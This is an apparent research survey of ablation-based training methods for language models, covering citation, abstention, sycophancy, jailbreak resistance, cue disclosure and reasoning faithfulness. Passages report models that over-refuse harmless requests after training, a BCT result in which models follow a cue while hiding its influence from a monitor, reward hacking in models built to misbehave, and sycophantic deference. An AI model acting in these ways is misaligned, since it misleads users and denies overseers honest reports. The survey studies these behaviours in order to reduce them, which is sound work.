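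When two sentences state the same fact, citing both would score far higher than citing one, because deleting both removes the evidence. The reward therefore favors citing every copy of a fact, which also encourages long citations. This is less of a problem for ContextCite because some of its random deletions remove both copies, so each sentence gets part of the credit.

The other difficulty is that the model may have learned the fact in training. If a document mentions that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence hardly changes the probability that the model will state the fact, even though citing the sentence is correct. Chuang and colleagues intend citations to show which sentences caused the model to make a statement, but GPT-4o's scores measure whether the sentences support it. The rise in F1 suggests that the two usually agree in long documents, where the model can get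 most of the details only from the text. They probably disagree more often on famous facts.

One option is to leave out questions the model can answer from memory. In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues, 2024), a model answered questions about Wikipedia articles with and without the relevant passage. The answer with the passage became the chosen response, and one without it became the rejected response. A separate program measured how strongly the answers contradicted each other, and a question was kept only if the answers without the passage, on average, contradicted the one with it. Questions the model could already answer produced little contradiction, so they were dropped.

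The filter also removed questions where the answers generated with the passage contradicted each other, since the chosen response might then be wrong. GPT-4 judged that the models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters answered more truthfully when trained on the filtered pairs than on all the pairs, but the 13-billion-parameter model did not. The questions appear without the passage during training, so these pairs teach the model facts rather than how to rely on a document.

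### Answering with the evidence and abstaining without it

A model that relies on its document should answer when the evidence is present and decline when it is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark that tests this. Each question comes with two contexts, a sufficient one that contains the answer and an insufficient one that lacks the key information. The model is instructed to use only the context and to reply "I don't know" if it isn't enough.

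For example, one question is about the year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient passage is identical but lacks those words.

For questions that need only one passage (single-hop), Qwen3-32B rewrote the passage to remove the answer. Two postgraduate students then checked the results and kept 762 of 1,000. For questions that combine several passages (multi-hop), the researchers replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one. Two other parts of the benchmark, described below, use documents with true facts and documents with altered facts.

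The researchers tested 39 open models, the newest from April 2026. Thirty-five of them answered when the context lacked sufficient evidence more often than they abstained when it had enough. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9 percent of the questions with insufficient contexts and abstained on 6.4 percent of those with sufficient ones. When it reasoned before answering, the first rate rose to 56.6 percent and the second fell to 2.1 percent.

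To train models to do better, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with these rewards:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient context | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The reward penalizes a correct answer from memory when the context is insufficient, because the model is supposed to use only the context. If half of the contexts are sufficient, a model that always abstains has an average reward of 0, and so does a model that always answers and is right whenever the context is sufficient. To do better, a model has to distinguish sufficient contexts from insufficient ones.

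A model can learn to tell sufficient contexts from insufficient ones by a shortcut if the two kinds come from different datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sufficient multi-hop contexts and insufficient single-hop contexts, then on the reverse, and finally on both a sufficient and an insufficient context for every question. The table shows the errors of Llama-3.1-8B on each kind of question.

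| Training contexts | Multi-hop: answers without evidence | Multi-hop: abstains with evidence | Single-hop: answers without evidence | Single-hop: abstains with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
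| Both contexts for every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

With mismatched contexts, the model mostly learned to answer one kind of question and abstain on the other, and which kind it answered changed when the datasets were reversed. Training on both contexts for every question removes this shortcut because the type of question no longer predicts the right response. The effect was weaker for Qwen3-4B, where mismatched training still improved performance on multi-hop questions, though less than paired training did.

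Pairing doesn't remove every shortcut. Qwen3-32B rewrote all the insufficient single-hop passages and none of the sufficient ones, so a model could in principle learn to recognize rewritten text. The paired model also did well on the two parts of the benchmark with no counterpart in training, but the insufficient contexts there came from the same rewriting process, so this result doesn't rule out the shortcut. Nobody checked the training data by hand. The students rejected about a quarter of the single-hop test passages, so a similar share of the training passages may still contain the answer. On those passages, the model would lose reward for answering correctly.

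The ratio of the two contexts mattered as much as pairing them. These are Llama-3.1-8B's averages over the four parts of the benchmark, calculated from the paper's results. The last column counts a question only if the model answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it.

| Share of sufficient contexts in training | Answers without evidence | Abstains with evidence | Both responses right |
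|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Training only on sufficient contexts nearly eliminated abstention, and training only on insufficient ones eliminated correct answers. An even mixture worked best here, although the best proportion depends on how often real documents lack the answer. The results were similar when the reward penalized wrong answers as heavily as abstention. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following mostly changed little, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 34.9 to 31.0 percent after paired training.

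The model trained only on sufficient contexts also shows how much a model can answer from memory. With the key information removed from the true documents, it still answered 30.0 percent of the questions correctly. With the alteration removed from the altered documents, which are paired with the same questions, it gave the altered answer only 1.8 percent of the time. If the remaining text had revealed the answers, the two figures should have been closer, so most of the 30 percent probably came from memory.

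### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

The altered documents come from ConFiQA, a dataset that *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to train models to follow documents. Each document is a true description with one or more facts replaced. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American, and Željko Komšić becomes the president of the United States. The question asks who is head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The chosen response reasons from the document and answers Komšić, while the rejected one reasons from the real facts and answers Charles III.

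The two responses in each pair follow the same sentence templates, so they differ in content but hardly in style. DPO on these pairs made models follow the altered documents more often. For Qwen2-7B, the rate on the simplest questions rose from 24.0 to 74.3 percent. Averaged over ConFiQA's three parts, the relative gains ranged from 35 percent for Llama2-7B, which already followed documents fairly often, to 280 percent for Qwen2-7B.

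Before training, models resisted false documents much more on ConFiQA than in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. GPT-4o followed the altered document on only 12.1 percent of the simplest questions. One reason may be that ConFiQA places false facts about famous people within otherwise accurate descriptions, which makes the errors easier to notice. The models also differ, because Jiang and colleagues' main results are for base models without instruction tuning.

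Replacing the answer in a document with a false one can show whether a model follows the document, even if the model has already learned the true answer. Deletion can't show this, because such a model gives the true answer just as readily without the document. But with replacement, the response treated as correct in every training pair is false in the real world. A model could lower its loss by learning to contradict facts it learned earlier, or to accept any document, however implausible. Bi and colleagues checked the models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores changed by at most about two points. But those questions come without documents, so the test can't show whether the models became more likely to accept implausible documents.

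Context-DPO also never trains on a document with the answer missing, so it doesn't teach the model to abstain. Training on PFaithBench's pairs improved both behaviors, even though those pairs contained no deliberately altered facts. Llama-3.1-8B gave the altered answer 47.0 percent of the time when the document contained it, up from 29.6 percent before training. When the altered fact was missing, it abstained 87.7 percent of the time, up from 53.0 percent.

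## Removing a cue that should not affect the answer

People often tell a model what they think the answer is, and models tend to agree with them. This is called sycophancy. To reduce it, researchers delete the opinion from the prompt and use the model's answer to the edited prompt as the training target, not as a rejected response.

### The recipe

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method of Chua and colleagues, starts from multiple-choice questions and adds a cue, a remark such as "I think the answer is B" that points to an option without giving evidence for it. Write $x$ for the question with the cue and $x'$ for the question alone. The model answers $x'$, and its response $y$ becomes the target for $x$:

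$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x').$$

The training data for GPT-3.5 included 10,000 such examples, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the cue, which appeared at varying places in the prompt. Another 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, kept the model from learning to ignore instructions. A control model was trained in the same way on its own responses, but without cues in the prompts.

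The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and order rows, it shows how often the model changed its answer. All the test questions come from datasets not used in training.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
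| Same question shown earlier with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares that mark the answers in examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Examples of bets judged by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86 percent and the effect of the eight other cues by an average of 37 percent. The control reduced them by 28 and 12 percent, so about a third of the benefit came from extra training on the model's own text.

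Transfer was weakest for arguments and for the order of the options. An argument offers reasoning that the model can copy, which may be harder to ignore than a bare suggestion. Order involves no text that the model could learn to ignore, and $x'$ doesn't exist for this cue because options always appear in some order. Transfer was also weaker when the trained cue had a single phrasing, with an average reduction of only 20 percent on the other cues. BCT didn't make the model's answers more consistent when GPT-4 reworded the questions, so it taught something broader than ignoring one phrase but much narrower than consistency in general.

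Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, about as much as in the control. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, which suggests that the model sometimes ignored text it needed for the task.

### Matching activations instead of outputs

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with a method that doesn't use responses at all. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token at each layer. It trains the activations under the cued prompt to match those of the original model under the uncued one:

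$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x) - h_{\text{ref},t,l}(x') \big\|^2.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, where $t$ ranges only over the suffix that the two prompts share. Matching more tokens made training unstable.

In a first test without training, copying activations from the uncued run into the cued one raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 percent. Copying at a single layer raised it to 65 percent.

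They also applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, to get the model to comply. They removed the wrapper and used the refusal of the plain request as the target. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. The DPO version pairs the cued prompt with the uncued answer as the chosen response and the cued answer as the rejected one.

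| Training | Avoids the suggested wrong answer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Complies with harmful requests | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |

Gemini already avoided most suggestions, which left little room for improvement. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT raised the share of avoided suggestions from 67.8 to 79.5 percent, and ACT raised it to 80.1 percent. DPO was the best method on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini.

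BCT nearly eliminated compliance with the jailbreaks in this test, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The training data probably explain much of this over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and complied with the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. A model can lower its loss on such data by refusing anything that looks like a wrapped request. Including wrapped harmless requests, with ordinary answers as targets, would penalize that strategy. Irpan and colleagues left out such data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect a better mixture to fix the problem.

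The model also learns other features of how the targets were written. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers by GPT-3.5, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, which is a good reason to use the model's own current answers as targets. Even those can harm the model if they are in the wrong format. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), some targets contained an answer but no reasoning, and a model trained on them learned to skip reasoning and collapsed.

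### Teaching a style without its instruction

The removed part can also be an instruction that the developer wants the model to follow all the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024) has a model summarize news articles with and without an instruction to censor names and places. The censored summary becomes the chosen response and the ordinary summary becomes the rejected one, both paired with the prompt that lacks the instruction. This method moves an answer from the longer prompt to the shorter one, which is the opposite of what BCT does.

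Mistral-7B-Instruct's summaries mentioned 4.37 names and places on average, or 1.25 when the prompt included the instruction to censor them. After training on 1,000 pairs, the average was 0.20 without the instruction. Training therefore removed more than the instruction did, perhaps because DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected summaries after the model has matched its examples.

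The method depends on how well the model follows the instruction. Butcher also tried a much vaguer request, to be unbiased. Training toward those answers lowered the score on BBQ, a test of social bias where higher is better, from 61.7 to 59.4 percent. It also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 81.8 to 61.4 percent. Butcher got better results by asking for subtly biased answers and using them as the rejected responses and the ordinary answers as the chosen ones. This raised BBQ to 66.9 percent and HellaSwag to 84.2 percent. Apparently, the model could produce bias on request more reliably than it could remove it. These are small experiments on one model, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

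A style trained this way is only a default. When a user asked for full names, the censoring model went back to mentioning them, 1.78 on average. To prevent this, Butcher attached the response pair to the prompt containing the request and marked the answer written without the request as chosen, as in Irpan and colleagues' DPO version. The average fell to 0.32. The same procedure could teach a model to ignore a reasonable request, because the pair doesn't show which requests should be ignored.

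### When the cue is right

The answer a user suggests may be correct. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether trained models still benefit from correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two other methods, one that matches the model's attention patterns and one that matches answer rates (described below). They then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue that named either the right answer or a different wrong one.

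Before training, the models followed each kind of cue, correct or wrong, on more than half of these questions. After training, both rates were much lower and had fallen by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

This follows from the training objectives, since a model minimizes each of them by ignoring the cue. Ignoring it was also sensible, because the cue was right in only 239 of the 1,213 training questions. In 144 of those 239, Gemma's answer without the cue was different from the correct answer the cue suggested, so BCT trained the model to replace a right suggestion with a wrong answer.

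The test is hard, however, because following only the correct cues requires a model to recognize an answer that it failed to find by itself. The original models couldn't do this well either, so training didn't destroy an ability to judge suggestions. The harm from training depends on how often real users are right, and they are probably right more often than these cues were.

Better targets did not solve the problem. In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues kept correct targets, corrected wrong ones if the cue was right, and dropped the question otherwise. On Gemma, correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and resistance to wrong cues became weaker. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more promising, citing a study that rewarded models for correct answers while the cue was right half the time. Those models maintained their performance when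 the cue was right.

The effect of training also depended on the cue's position. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they tested with the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT reduced wrong-cue following by less than a tenth on either model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before training. Training with cues in four positions made BCT work for cues at the end too, but on Llama it halved BCT's effect for cues at the front.

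### Copying what the model already does

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Irpan and colleagues warn that if the model doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in various ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. No method reduced sycophancy in more than 42 percent of the runs on models trained to be sycophantic. Two of the methods did better on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, reducing it in 80 percent of the runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to reinforce bad behavior that is stable across prompts and suppress bad behavior that is fragile.

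Five of the seven methods select or revise the model's own outputs without removing a cue, so the overall pattern is better evidence about training on a model's own text than about BCT. The models were also built to misbehave, and ordinary models may respond differently.

### Influence that the model no longer mentions

A BCT target never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one. When the target includes reasoning, a model can move closer to it either by ignoring the cue or by following the cue without mentioning it. Chua and colleagues checked by hand how often GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion when it gave the suggested wrong answer. The share fell from 4 percent to zero after training, a change too small to show whether the model had learned to follow the cue without mentioning it.

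Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence with gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained both models to ignore arguments for a wrong answer, then looked at questions where adding a cue switched the answer to the cued option. On these questions, BCT substantially reduced how often the models mentioned the cue, both for the trained cue and on average across five others. Controls trained without cues mentioned it about as often as before.

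Chance could also explain part of this. Sampling is random, so some switches happen without any influence from the cue, and an accurate explanation of those switches wouldn't mention it. If BCT removes many of the switches that the cue caused, chance switches make up a larger share of the rest. But for gpt-oss-20b, mentions of the five other cues fell even though BCT didn't reduce switching on them on average, which looks like concealment.

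Their alternative, rate matching (RMCT), applies no direct pressure to the reasoning. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that match the cued option when the cue is present and $p'$ the share when it is absent. Each response to the cued prompt earns

$$r = -(p - p')(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the cued answer 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it, a cued answer earns −0.21 and any other answer earns 0.14. The model can mention the cue or not without changing its reward, as long as its answer stays the same.

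On cues not used in training, RMCT reduced switching as much as BCT on Llama and more on gpt-oss-20b, without significantly reducing mentions of any of them. Mentions of the trained cue did fall for gpt-oss-20b, so the method doesn't fully prevent concealment. RMCT needed only 64 questions, while BCT needed about 2,000, but RMCT needed 256 responses to each question. Imran and colleagues counted even oblique references as mentions, and a monitor that didn't know about the cue might miss those.

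### Training a model to report what the cue did

Training can make the model disclose a cue's influence instead of removing that influence. Ablation supplies the correct disclosure, because running the model without the cue shows whether the answer changes and to what.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a randomly chosen hint, such as "Hint: A". They ran the model with and without the hint, then trained a copy of it to state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Removing the hint changed about half of the answers, so the copy couldn't succeed by always giving the same report.

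| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Whole report correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% | 35.3% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler explanation for this task is that a copy of Qwen could ignore the hint, answer the question itself and report the result, which would usually match the original's answer because the two models are so similar. Such a report is still useful, but it requires no insight into how the hint had its effect. The reports also describe the fixed original model, and training may change how the copy responds to hints.

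Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the model to disclose the influence in the reasoning it writes before answering. The procedure has five steps:

1. The software adds a cue to a question with two options.
2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
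4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training raises the probability of reasoning that led to a correct prediction and lowers that of the reasoning it replaced.

These steps repeat for several rounds, so the comparison stays current as the model changes. The training data also include many of the model's responses to the uncued questions, which keeps those answers stable.

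Training gpt-oss-120b on 1,000 questions with six kinds of cue raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected on a set of logic problems from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. A simulator given only the answers didn't improve, so the gain came from what the model wrote in its reasoning. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less than training.

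Rewriting worked better than plain reinforcement learning with the same reward. On six cues the model had not seen in training, rewriting scored 81 percent on a measure that combines detection with avoiding false alarms, and reinforcement learning scored about 67 percent. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting shortened it slightly to 133.

The model may still follow the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and suggests that it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that most people would call it wrong, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the answer the user suggested. A monitor can now detect the deference, but the user gets the same answer as before.

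Cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, remained difficult. With Qwen3-235B, training raised the combined score only from 53 to 57 percent for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 percent for cues in favor of an option. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier findings that language models handle negation poorly.

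## Masking rationales

In research on explaining models, "rationale" can mean either the part of an input that supports an answer, such as the words in a review that justify its rating, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls the first a highlight explanation and the second a chain of thought. Researchers ablate both. Ablating highlighted input can teach a model which part of the input to use, while ablating a chain of thought tests whether the model uses its written reasoning at all.

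### Marking the words that support a label

Researchers often train two networks together to mark words in an input. A selector marks a small share of the words, for example 10 percent, and a classifier predicts the label from the marked words alone. The selector gets no examples of correctly marked words, but training pushes it toward the words $X_M$ that have the highest mutual information $I(X_M; Y)$ with the label $Y$.

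A selector can mark the wrong text when two topics vary together. Beers that smell good usually taste good, so a selector that should find the evidence for a smell rating may mark a sentence about taste. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) address this by weakening the link between the topics in the training data. They start with an imperfect selector, use a language model to replace the words it marked with text that fits the opposite label, and flip the label.

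The review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific" has a positive smell rating. In its counterfactual copy, the beer smells awful and tastes terrific, and the smell rating is negative. A new selector trains on both. Praise for the taste now appears with both ratings, so it doesn't help predict the smell rating, while the words about smell are as informative as before. Strictly, this method replaces the words about smell rather than deleting them. Deletion would leave a review for which neither rating is right.

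### When the selector marks the wrong words

If the selector marks the taste sentence by mistake, the copy describes a beer that smells great and tastes terrible, but its smell rating is negative. A classifier trained on this pair can succeed only by using taste, so the augmentation removes the smell signal it was meant to preserve.

Suppose this happens in a share $\alpha$ of the reviews. Write $X_1$ for the words about smell, $X_2$ for the words about taste, and a superscript $a$ for the augmented data. Then

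$$p(Y^a \mid X_1^a) = \alpha\, p(Y) + (1-\alpha)\, p(Y \mid X_1), \qquad p(Y^a \mid X_2^a) = (1-\alpha)\, p(Y) + \alpha\, p(Y \mid X_2).$$

Plyler and colleagues count the augmentation as helpful if taste loses more information about the label than smell does. If both are equally informative at the start, the selector's error rate must be below 50 percent. The limit is higher if taste starts out more informative than smell, and lower if it starts out less informative.

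The condition may be stricter than necessary. In an invented example, the words about smell match the rating 75 percent of the time, the words about taste match it 65 percent, and the selector errs on 20 percent of reviews. After augmentation, smell matches 70 percent of the time and taste 53 percent. Smell has lost slightly more information than taste (0.070 bits versus 0.063), so the condition fails. But smell is now more than 40 times as informative as taste, up from about three times before.

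The table shows precision, the share of marked words that human annotators also marked. The "decorrelated" reviews come from a subset in which the ratings for different qualities are less correlated. As a control, the researchers generated new text without flipping the label.

| Rating to predict | Original data | New text, same label | New text, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1% | 31.4% | 39.8% |
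| Beer appearance, correlated | 56.3% | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Beer smell, correlated | 45.4% | 41.7% | 61.8% |
| Beer palate, correlated | 35.0% | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Beer appearance, decorrelated | 86.9% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Beer smell, decorrelated | 79.7% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Beer palate, decorrelated | 46.4% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

On the correlated reviews, only flipping the label helped, as the argument predicts. Where there was a gain on the decorrelated reviews, the control achieved most of it, so much of the gain came from more varied text. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 10 points. Replacing the marked words with dictionary antonyms did worse than no augmentation on all seven tasks.

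### Repeating the augmentation

A better selector should produce better counterfactual copies, which should train a still better selector. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) repeats the procedure until the markings stop improving, which took at most five rounds. The selector marks one sentence per review, and the method replaces that sentence with one the selector marked in a review with the opposite label. It therefore no longer needs a language model to write the new text.

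The researchers point out that augmentation helped even though the original selectors made more errors than the 2022 condition allows. Their explanation is that some errors do less harm than the analysis assumed. If the software replaces the sentence about taste with "It smells terrible", the beer in the copy smells both great and terrible, which is nonsense but doesn't teach the classifier that bad taste means bad smell. To make such cases more common, the researchers take replacement sentences only from reviews that the classifier labeled correctly and with high confidence.

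In a simplified model with two signals, the error rate shrinks with every round if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, it grows until the words about smell carry no information and the selector follows only taste. Repetition therefore amplifies whichever signal the selector mostly follows at the start.

| Rating to predict | No augmentation | One round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
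| Beer appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Beer smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Beer palate | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
| Hotel location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotel service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| Headphone connectivity (generated reviews) | 50.3% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Restaurants (generated reviews) | 54.6% | 51.5% | 57.4% |

These precision figures are averages over three runs. Repetition gave the highest average on every task. The runs agreed closely for smell and location, but the standard deviation was 17 to 21 points for palate, cleanliness and restaurants. The selector learned to pick sentences about food in two of the three restaurant runs and something else in the third. Only the test reviews have human markings, so a low training loss doesn't show which outcome occurred.

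The two networks can also create a shortcut by themselves. The selector could mark a comma in every positive review and a period in every negative one, so that the classifier could read the label from the punctuation. Plyler and colleagues mention this worst case, in which the selector makes the decision and the marked text explains nothing. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) similarly warns that spurious correlations can arise even in clean datasets.

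### Removing the object or changing the background

With images, people can draw a box around the object, which avoids selector errors but costs labor. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used such markings in two ways. They either removed the object, filled the hole and changed the label to "not $y$", or kept the object and its label and changed the background. For an image $x'$ without its object, the loss is

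$$-\log\big(1 - p(y \mid x')\big),$$

which falls as the model becomes less confident that the object is there. They used rectangular holes in one dataset because an object-shaped hole reveals the object.

One test used Waterbirds, a set of composite photos in which 95 percent of waterbirds appear against a water background and 95 percent of landbirds against a land background. The table shows accuracy on photos that follow this pattern and on photos that reverse it.

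| Training data | Usual backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Plus photos with the bird removed | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Plus photos with the background replaced by noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Plus both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Removing the bird helped more on the reversed photos but lowered accuracy on the usual ones. With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the model learns to answer "landbird" when it sees an empty lake. This counteracts the link between water and waterbirds, but the answer is wrong because the photo has no bird in it. Chang and colleagues also tried a more accurate target, equal probability for every class, but it worked poorly for removing the correlation.

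The results also depended on what filled the hole. The figures above come from using a generative model to fill it with more background. When the researchers used shuffled pixels instead, accuracy on reversed backgrounds fell to 71.7 percent, below that of the original training. On wildlife photos from new camera locations, removing the animal barely helped, whichever filling they used.

They compared these methods with a direct penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the object. A strong penalty made the model focus most on the birds, but its accuracy on reversed backgrounds fell to 72.4 percent. Training on photos without the bird barely changed the model's focus but raised accuracy by 9.5 points. A map of a model's focus is therefore weak evidence about whether the background affects its answer.

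### Tests for written reasoning

Suppose a model must say how many knives there are on a table with six places and two knives at each. It writes "six places times two knives is 12" and answers 12. Researchers can edit this reasoning in several ways and have the model answer again:

- Truncation cuts off the end of the reasoning.
- Corruption adds a mistake, such as three knives at each place.
- Filler replaces all of the reasoning with dots.
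- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning.

Write $c$ for the original reasoning and $c'$ for the edited version. The usual score is the drop in the probability of the original answer,

$$p(y \mid x, c) - p(y \mid x, c').$$

A large drop after truncation, corruption or filler suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning. After paraphrasing, the answer should stay the same.

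### Early training methods: PINTO and FRODO

An early method lowers the model's confidence when its reasoning is damaged. In Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO* (not the groups behind mDPO or PAPO), a model with 20 billion parameters writes an argument for each option of a multiple-choice question, and a model with 220 million parameters chooses among them. The small model also trains on copies in which the software has hidden the arguments or replaced 30 percent of their tokens at random. For these copies, the target is

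$$Q' = (1-\epsilon)\,Q + \epsilon\,U,$$

where $Q$ puts all probability on the right answer and $U$ spreads it evenly over the options. With five options and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the target for the right answer falls from 100 to 60 percent.

The right answer still has the highest target probability, so the model learns to choose it without the arguments, only less confidently. This may explain why hiding the arguments did not work well alone. Wang and colleagues measured how much better another model predicts the small model's choice when it sees the arguments as well as the question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, this score was 18.8 after ordinary training, 17.4 with hiding alone, 22.5 with token replacement alone, and 24.2 with both. Hiding alone also scored below ordinary training on two of the other three datasets.

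In a further test, the small model received arguments written for a different, randomly chosen question. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 2.6 points, compared with a 0.9-point drop after ordinary training. But a model trained without any arguments was only three points less accurate than PINTO, so the arguments added little accuracy to begin with.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) present FRODO, which trains models on wrong reasoning as well as right. They first gave models the original question with reasoning written for a slightly different one. For example, they paired a question about whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan with reasoning about Poseidon and Neptune. A fall in accuracy shows that the reasoning affects the answer.

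On grade-school math, swapping the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points and GPT-4's by 21. GPT-4 often identified the swapped reasoning as wrong and then reasoned correctly. Such corrections count as weaker dependence in this test, but most users would prefer a model that makes them.

FRODO trains one small model to write reasoning, using DPO with correct reasoning as chosen and counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning as rejected. Another small model learns to answer from the reasoning. Write $r_w$ for correct reasoning, $r_l$ for counterfactual reasoning, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the answers they lead to. Two of its loss terms are

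$$-\log p(y_w \mid x, r_w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p(y_l \mid x, r_l).$$

The correct and counterfactual reasoning are paired with the same question, so the model can't answer from the question alone. A margin term is meant to make the right answer score higher with the correct reasoning than with the counterfactual reasoning, but the printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward the opposite.

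A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on correct reasoning scored 65.1 percent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, while one trained with FRODO scored 82.1 percent. The drop in accuracy when the reasoning is swapped measures how much the model depends on it. With FRODO, this drop grew from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA, but only from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of multiple-choice questions.

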